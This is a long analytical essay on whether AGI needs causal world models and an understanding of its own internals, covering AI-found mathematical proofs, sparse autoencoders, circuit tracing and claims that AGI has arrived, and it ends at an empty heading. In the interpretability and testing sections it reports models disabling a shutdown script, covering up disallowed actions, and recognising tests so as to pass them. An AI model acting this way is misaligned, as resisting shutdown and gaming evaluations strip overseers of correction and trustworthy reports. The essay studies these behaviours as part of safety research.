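The theorem applies only to agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals depend only on its next action need not contain a world model. They also trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered world models from them with a low average error.

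Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new surroundings. Suppose opening a valve makes a gauge rise and a lamp light up at the same moment. A robot can use this fact for any goal without knowing whether the gauge triggers the lamp. It needs that knowledge only if its surroundings change, such as when someone disconnects the gauge.

The theorem also doesn't cover the many real situations in which an agent sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

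### Having a model without designing or reading it

Both theorems hold no matter how developers build and train the agent, so it doesn't need a built-in world model. Richens and colleagues nevertheless see their result as a reason to build explicit world models, as Yann LeCun proposes, because an agent has to learn one anyway. The same result also explains how an ordinary network could acquire a world model without a special component, by training on enough varied tasks.

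"World model" therefore has at least two meanings in this debate: information that shapes an agent's choices, or a separate part of the system that simulates the world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, but also argues that the language environments in which AI agents work still lack a general-purpose one, and describes training one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that researchers use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators. The theorems support the claim that AGI needs the information, but not that it needs a separate simulator.

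People may also be unable to understand the model. Richens and Everitt suggest that an interpretable causal model can always be extracted from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. However, their method requires testing the controller under a very large number of changes, and it describes the result using variables the experimenter already has. A complete causal model of a living cell might be accurate and still be too large for anyone to follow. An AGI could therefore need a causal model without needing to be interpretable.

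### Experiments on language models

The theorems show what a very robust agent must have learned, but not whether any existing language model is that robust. Researchers have tested this by looking for world models inside trained networks.

A well-known experiment with the board game Othello provides evidence in favour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT network to predict legal moves from written lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They found a representation inside the network of which player's discs were on which squares. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Richens and Everitt point out that this worked even for board positions unlike any in the training data, so the network was using the representation in a way that resembles a causal model.

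Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported contrary evidence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the networks learned to produce valid routes almost every time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from these routes included streets that don't exist. In one test, closing 1 per cent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

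This result is compatible with the theorems, because a network that can't handle a few closed roads isn't robust enough for them to apply. It also shows that good performance under familiar conditions is weak evidence of a world model. Networks trained on random journeys handled detours better than those trained on sensible ones, which suggests that varied training helps.

Both experiments used small networks trained on one kind of data. Large language models have also done well on written tests of causal reasoning, but Richens and Everitt note that researchers disagree about whether the models are really reasoning causally. Many statistics textbooks include a version of the hospital puzzle, so a model could solve it from memory. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because it could not have known from memory alone what its actions would do in games that were not public.

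In Epoch AI's test, Astra failed to recognise that its own output limit had caused the missing answers, which points the other way. The theorems allow for a system that has causal knowledge but doesn't use it. Richens and colleagues show only that an agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses it when planning.

### Deutsch's demand for new explanations

The physicist David Deutsch thinks an AGI must be able to create new explanations, as scientists do, as well as model the causes at work in a familiar world. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) traces this idea to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that theories begin as guesses, which no amount of observation can supply, and that people then try to refute them. Velthoven and Marcus argue that current AI works the wrong way round, because it adjusts probabilities to fit its data,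 and that it "does not formulate new scientific explanations".

Deutsch thinks AGI is possible, but only after a breakthrough in philosophy shows how people create and criticise explanations. He compares trying to build an AGI without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough. His claim covers both what an AGI must be able to do and what its developers must know first.

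Two results from November 2026 bear on both claims. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, which he guided until its work went well beyond what he could follow. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

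The VP ≠ VNP problem concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger grids, the formulas also differ only in some of their signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that a computer can find the determinant of an $n \times n$ grid in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no sequence of additions and multiplications could compute the permanent within such a limit.

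According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), for more than forty years nobody had proved that the permanent needs more than about $n^2 \log n$ operations. Anthropic's paper proves that it needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$. Ignoring a constant in the exponent, this is $n^{(\log n)^{1/3}}$. The power of $n$ grows slowly, reaching 3 when $n$ is about 134 million, but it has no upper limit, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker but also enough to prove Valiant's conjecture.

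These proofs needed new ideas. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the work goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of another long-standing conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that problem for many years, said in messages quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

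If a new explanation is a fruitful guess that survives severe criticism, these systems seem to have produced several, which a proof checker tested very strictly. That is strong evidence against the claim that developers need a theory of creativity first, because nobody had one.

Deutsch's supporters could reply that people chose the problems and that Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But guidance can't account for all the recent results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. The reply about choosing problems is stronger, because Popper and Deutsch were mainly concerned with theories of how the world works. Inventing such a theory means deciding what needs explaining, not only answering a question that someone else has stated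 exactly.

The proofs also aren't evidence for or against the claim that AGI needs causal models. Number theory doesn't involve predicting the effects of interventions, so a system could be brilliant at it and still draw the wrong causal conclusions from the hospital's records.

### Whether a proof of millions of lines explains anything

The Riemann proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports no errors from compiling all 175,187 files or from running a second, independently written checker. The Lean community confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Torres observes that these checks do not explain the proof.

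In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A machine can check a logical proof without understanding it, while an intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. Writing about OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, they argue that a result with only a logical proof is an answer but not yet a solution.

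In the hospital example, a randomised trial could show that the treatment works without showing how. A Lean proof provides the same kind of certainty, but it also contains every step of the reasoning, so it may include an explanation that is hard to find. People have started trying to extract one. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

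Some proofs found with AI are much easier to read than others. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with a 70-page paper. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three recent proofs by how "digested" they were, with a human-readable proof about idealised fluids first and the Riemann proof last. Tao (2026) had warned in September that a mainly AI-generated solution could stop a problem from leading to further advances.

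These concerns are about what people gain from a proof, not whether the AI system itself understands why a theorem is true. A fair test of the system's understanding would be whether it can use the same ideas to simplify the argument or solve other problems. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof, which is some evidence that it can, although people also worked on that version.

A written proof can differ from the one a computer checked. Torres describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's written proof for the Navier–Stokes problem did not correspond to the Lean proof released with it. Studying the written argument would not have shown readers why the checked one works, much as Claude's description of carrying the 1 did not reveal how it had added 36 and 59. AI can also help people understand such papers. Moshkovitz found the October paper impossible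 to read without AI, and when she asked Astra for a clear statement of one part of the argument, the model put one together from claims scattered across the paper.

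## Whether developers must understand an AI system's internals first

Developers might need to understand how an AI system works to build AGI at all (the engineering claim), or only to build and deploy it safely (the safety claim). This understanding matters more for AI systems than for mathematical proofs. Mathematicians can use a theorem whose proof nobody can follow if a computer has checked every line, but no comparable check exists for an AI system.

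### Building what nobody understands

The engineering claim rests on the idea that trial and error cannot reach a goal that nobody understands. Suppose one program of 1,000 binary digits would be an AGI. There are about $10^{301}$ programs of that length, too many to try one by one. Developers therefore need to know which changes bring them closer, and Deutsch's comparison with skyscrapers implies that they can't know this without a theory of what they are building. Someone who doesn't understand flight could mistake each new floor of a skyscraper for progress towards making it fly.

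This is a good argument against blind guessing, but training is guided by the model's error. At each step, the training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers therefore need a score that keeps improving as the model approaches the goal, which is much less demanding than having a theory of the goal. Whether improving any such score can produce general intelligence is still disputed. Reducing error in predicting text has brought models remarkably far, but nobody has an equally good score for the kind of judgment that models lacked in Epoch AI's tests.

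Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding it first, by preserving variations that helped organisms reproduce over more than three billion years. This disproves the claim that general intelligence can arise only if someone understands it first, but it doesn't show that the method is practical for developers. Evolution involved far more organisms than any computer could simulate in detail. Also, only an intelligent species can ask how it arose, so people would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet even if it had failed to evolve on nearly every other one. Developers do have one advantage over evolution, which is that they can directly reward the abilities they want, whereas natural selection favored only reproduction.

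Steam engines are an example of deliberate engineering. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. But although Newcomen lacked a general theory of heat, he knew his own machine because he had designed every piston and valve, and anyone could see whether it was pumping water. Carnot's theory was also useful later, when Rudolf Diesel started from it to design a more efficient engine.

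Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every number in a neural network and can repeat any experiment on it exactly, yet typically don't know how it performs a task. They write that networks "aren't built; they're grown". Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei similarly compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025).

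Language models are therefore better evidence than steam engines that developers can improve a system without understanding its internals. Developers got from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra without understanding how either worked inside. Anyone who thinks AGI requires such understanding needs to explain why progress without it will stop before AGI.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to interpret a network is to find out what activates each of its neurons, the simple units that the weights connect. This sometimes worked in image models. Amodei describes a car-detecting neuron that responded when other neurons detected wheels below the car. When Anthropic's researchers studied language models, they could interpret a few neurons immediately, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

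He attributes the mixture to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair, such as neurons 1 and 2 for "car" and neurons 3 and 4 for "Tuesday". Every neuron then takes part in three unrelated concepts, so its activity alone doesn't show which one is present. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. If all four neurons are active, the cause might be "car" and "Tuesday", or one concept that uses neurons 1 and 3 and another that uses neurons 2 and 4.

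A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activity $x$ of a layer of neurons, converts it into a long list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{out}}\,f + b_{\text{out}}$$

The autoencoder learns the numbers in $W$ and $b$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

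$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The sum is a penalty on feature strength, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each pattern of activity from only a few features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the pattern of neuron activity that one feature represents. Researchers fix its length at 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the patterns huge.

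Suppose the activity of the four neurons is (2, 2, 0, 0). Two features that each stand for one neuron could rebuild it with strengths of 2 and 2, at a penalty of $4\lambda$. A single "car" feature with the pattern (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) could rebuild it with a strength of 2.83, at a penalty of $2.83\lambda$, so training favours the car feature. But the penalty also reduces the feature's strength. If $\lambda$ is 1, the total of error and penalty is lowest at a strength of 2.33 instead of 2.83, which leaves an error even though the autoencoder has found the right feature.

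Researchers then work out what each feature means from the text that activates it, often using another AI system to label the features. Anthropic found one for "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature and observe what changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

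### From features to circuits

To learn how a model produced an output, researchers need to know not just which features were active but which ones influenced which others. They call a group of connected features a circuit.

Sparse autoencoders make it difficult to trace how one feature affects a later one. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each of which transforms its input in its own non-linear way. The feature's effect therefore depends on whatever else is passing through those neurons. A transcoder avoids this problem by converting a layer's input into a few active features and predicting the layer's output from them. Its training objective is the same as a sparse autoencoder's, except that the error is the difference between the predicted and real output. With a transcoder,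 one feature's influence on a later one is its strength multiplied by the connection between them, so a feature with a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the later feature.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* describes how Anthropic's researchers put such components into an 18-layer language model to make a "replacement model" that is easier to read. For a given prompt, they can draw an attribution graph that shows the features involved and how they influence one another. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". The early graphs did not explain attention, the operations that move information between positions in a text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added an explanation of attention in *Tracing Attention Computation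 Through Feature Interactions*.

### How much the methods explain

Current methods explain only part of what a model does, and estimates of how much depend on the measure used. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the features found would be 3 per cent or less of the total. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement model matched the original model's next word on about half of a varied set of prompts. The Anthropic team that studied Claude 3.5 Haiku reported that it gained satisfying insight from its graphs for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what was happening inside the model.

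Matching a model's outputs is also a weak test of an explanation, because a replacement model could reach the same answer through different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the most detailed account of failures. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected classifiers built on their features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary ones, but they mostly did not. Results were similarly poor when the team tried to make a model forget chosen knowledge. The error in the autoencoders' reconstruction of the model's activity showed "no signs of going away". Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, another may take over, which hides what the disabled part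 did. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether the model knows anything about a person or place.

Some of this effort may have gone into solving the wrong problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's processing as sparsely as autoencoder features do. The company Goodfire reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of the neurons had a single recognisable role. These results suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than Amodei described, although knowing the role of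 each one is still far from knowing how thousands of them produce a decision.

### Two laboratories change their aims

In the same article, Google DeepMind's researchers said they had given up "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering" as their main aim. They wrote that they were disappointed by progress towards it, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps and reason at length. They now choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first, and judge methods by whether they solve the problem. They still described full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several".

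In one of their own investigations, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its chain of thought instead of tracing circuits, and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Its main focus had been a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

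His reasons differ from Google DeepMind's. He writes that models have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that someone has to find out why. He also expects reading a model's reasoning to become less useful, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more reasoning without writing it down. That method explained Gemini's behaviour, but it would fail on a model that did not write its reasoning down.

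Newer tools, such as the Jacobian lens, are intended for that situation. The lens averages, over many pieces of text, how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the output, and uses that average to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar patterns of activity, calculates an average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary.

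### Whether understanding has made models more capable

There is little sign that interpretability research has done much to make AI systems more capable. Amodei's history of the field lists discoveries about finished models and ways to diagnose their faults, but no advance in capability that came from them. If interpretability were technically necessary for building AGI, one might expect it to have contributed to capability already.

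Some smaller results suggest the opposite. Google DeepMind's team describes a project that compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked. The researchers let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result suggests that reasoning training largely teaches a model when to use skills it already has. Knowing this could help someone design better training, although developers had built reasoning models before anyone knew it.

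In another project, researchers fine-tuned a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They kept the model from learning to rely on the cue by blocking the unwanted concept inside the network during training. This is more promising for the engineering claim, because Sutskever and others think current methods can't fix poor generalisation. If developers could choose which concepts a model learns from, they might improve transfer directly.

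Interpretability and efficiency can also come from the same design. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) divides a network into a large number of single-neuron parts, only a tiny fraction of which are active at a time. Removing the non-linear step that designers usually apply to such parts made the network easier to interpret and improved its performance for the compute it used. This is evidence against the common assumption that an interpretable model must perform worse, but it doesn't show that developers must understand a model's internals to improve it.

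All of this shows at most that interpretability can help. To show that it is necessary, its advocates would need a case in which progress stalled and resumed only because developers better understood the system's internals. So far, scaling and new training methods have kept producing gains without such a case arising.

### Amodei's case for understanding before deployment

The safety claim is compatible with developers building AGI without understanding it. Amodei argues that many of AI's risks arise because models are opaque. Developers who don't know what produces harmful behaviour can't predict it, so they can't rule it out. They also find ways to trick a model into revealing dangerous information only by chance, but might block these systematically if they could see what information the model contained. Opacity also keeps AI out of some ordinary work, such as mortgage assessment, where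 the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

Deception is central to Amodei's argument. Behavioural tests work badly if the system might be trying to mislead the tester, and he compares them to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants an equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, whatever the model said. Developers would have to keep the scan separate from training, because rewarding a model for a clean scan might teach it to produce clean scans without removing the problem.

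Amodei wrote that advanced systems will be so important and so autonomous that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He did not ask for complete understanding, and said that each advance improves the odds. He also did not propose a law requiring developers to scan models, because it was not yet clear what such a law should require. His position is therefore weaker than requiring developers to solve interpretability before they deploy AGI.

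### Whether testing could be enough

People rely on many things they don't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody discovered how it worked until the 1970s. Regulators approve a drug mainly because trials show it is safe and effective, so perhaps they could approve AI systems the same way.

There is some evidence that developers can reduce an AI system's faults without first understanding what causes them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents judged their methods by scores on published tests and did not need a theory of each fault's cause. The best methods greatly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used, to longer audits and to models up to 4.7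 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the approach works only for faults that someone already knows how to measure.

Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI system could have motives quite unlike a person's and still behave safely, provided that it follows instructions on the inputs that matter. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he proposes starting with safe inputs, which are situations where the system could not successfully go rogue. But developers need to know how it will behave when it could succeed, and they can't safely find out by trying.

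Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's article, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern from the model's activity, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

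This case is strong evidence against relying on behaviour alone, because the tests had given a perfect result that was false. It is also evidence against requiring full understanding, because the researchers had a very incomplete picture of Sonnet 4.5's internals and the pattern they subtracted came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better than that pattern, despite years of work on them.

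Testing can also miss rare failures. If a system causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, 10,000 tests will miss it 99 per cent of the time, but 100 million uses would lead to about 100 catastrophes. Containment and constant monitoring could limit the damage, and a developer who combined them with testing might reasonably accept a system too weak to defeat these safeguards. The case for understanding a system's internals is strongest when the system is powerful enough to defeat them.

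Interpretability may not be ready before very powerful AI arrives. In April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. By December 2026, its team was investigating incidents after they happened, which is useful but is not the routine scan Amodei hoped for. He suggested that export controls on chips might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time to work on interpretability. Even the shortest gap between his two estimates, from the end of 2027 to April 2030, is longer than two years.

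### Whether the workings must make sense to people

Better tools will not help if people cannot understand what networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Without it, they argue, explaining networks by their mechanisms is intractable.

They are hopeful because the world has structure. An equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce every later position of an ideal pendulum, and a network that predicts well must have found similar regularities. But they acknowledge that a short description can be unintelligible, as a compressed computer file is. A system far more capable than people might also use concepts that no person has. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology rather than engineering, because the models'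 mechanisms emerge without anyone designing them. Biologists understand a great deal about cells but still can't predict everything a cell will do.

Even a complete, intelligible list of a system's active concepts could leave out what matters for safety. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole sentence isn't enough either, because a system can represent an earthquake as something it believes has happened or something it wants to bring about. He proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes that people could read without following the computations behind it.

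Another option is to use one AI system to understand another. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans to train an AI overseer on many experiments on another system, so that it can answer questions such as whether that system has an objective it wouldn't disclose. People would then need to trust the overseer, so Steinhardt wants it to turn each question into a criterion that people can test, and to produce data that meets the criterion.

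The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, would go further and replace the explanation with an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic failure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) hopes to detect structure in a model as training adds it, and to use that structure to calculate the estimate. Unlike testing, the calculation would not need an example of the failure, and no person would need to understand the model as a whole. Winer would then train the model to lower the estimate. Amodei warns against this kind of training, so the method would have to remain accurate on a model that training had pushed towards the method's blind spots.

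## Whether AGI already exists, and what that would show

Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, thinks AGI already exists. He also says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful", as Johnson reports for the University of California San Diego. If AGI does exist, then developers built it without understanding it, and explainability was not an engineering requirement. Whether Bergen is right that it exists depends partly on what the models can do but largely on what "AGI" means.

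### Arrival with the first language models

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, when models still got simple arithmetic wrong and invented court cases. They compared those models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every later computer is faster and more reliable.

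Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that the models were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input they could handle and the languages they used. In-context learning also made the models general in a way that matters more for transfer, by letting them attempt any task a user could describe, such as finding "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters. In Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, a kind of transfer is therefore what makes a model general.

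Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying in September 2026 that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate, so the first large language models could be general while barely articulate, just as a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On this view, GPT-3's failure at four-digit sums doesn't rule it out as an AGI. But most definitions require human-level ability as well as human breadth, and under those the failure counts against it.

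### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. They argue that current models meet a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Bergen is one of the four academics who wrote the comment.

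They look for evidence at three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In one experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73 per cent of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human. The next level is expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because so few people achieve it. They thought models had reached the first two levels. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 arguably reach the third, though only in one subject.

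*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a page on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises the comment, and the site's readers quote several of the comment's replies to objections.

One objection is that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but only because the master has finished learning. An employer filling a job that keeps changing would have good reason to prefer the faster learner.

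They compare hallucination, the tendency of models to state invented facts, to the false memories that people confidently assert. A reader replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, which helps others guess when to double-check, whereas a model's errors are much harder to predict. This is a fair criticism of the models' reliability, but the difference is one of degree.

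They dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that their own definition is based on what humans can do, so they can't easily object when critics also use humans as the standard. They can exclude cooking and carpentry only by deciding that these aren't cognitive tasks.

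Critics also object that models do not form goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only gave accurate answers when asked. Will Conner, another reader, thought this reply assumed that goals were unnecessary. He suggested that a general intelligence must transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle would also fail to meet OpenAI's definition, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

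### What OpenAI said about Astra

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on 3 September 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached AGI. He left users to decide whether the new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualifies. He said of the moment AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model." OpenAI's launch post for Astra, dated the same day, does not call the model AGI.

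*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes more of the briefing, as reported by the technology site *The New Stack*. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

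Other outlets disagreed about how much OpenAI had claimed. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the start of AGI as the company's charter defines it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) used weaker wording, that Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the company was not officially calling it AGI.

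Brockman's remarks are weak evidence that AGI already exists. He has an obvious interest in the answer, and he offered no test that Astra had passed and earlier models had failed. If AGI is defined as in the charter, the test results since then count against his remarks. Astra did not reach the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the best AI agent on the Center for AI Safety's index of freelance projects matched professionals on fewer than one in six projects.

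Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also says AGI has been achieved. R&D World reports that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia.

### What the critics find missing

Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the current companies took it up, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet. He described a system that would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency, and the chess reply doesn't answer it, because Bach cares about the learning itself. But Bach's standard is higher than human ability, so a machine could fall well short of it and still match people at most tasks.

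Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, had tried Astra. He found that it worked faster than he could but did nothing he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His experience is a small sample. In the launch post, OpenAI describes a result about prime numbers that Astra helped to prove. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that figure to 240, and the new proof lowers it to 186. Goertzel could say that improving a bound takes less imagination than deciding which problem is worth studying, but the proof of VP ≠ VNP makes it hard to argue that AI systems have no mathematical creativity.

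Gary Marcus stresses how often such announcements have been wrong. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. In September 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has been achieved internally" and took it back a few hours later. This record justifies caution about the next announcement, but it can't show that the announcement is false. Sceptics have a poor record too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people have changed the definition whenever machines got close to meeting it.

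On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) made a more specific prediction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world, and Epoch AI's results in October and November confirmed this. He denied that its success at ARC-AGI proved it was AGI, but he called it a genuine advance and was pleased that it writes symbolic models of the games it plays, something he had recommended for years. He also regretted that so little was known about how the system works, which left him less confident about what it could and couldn't do.

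### Whether behaviour is enough

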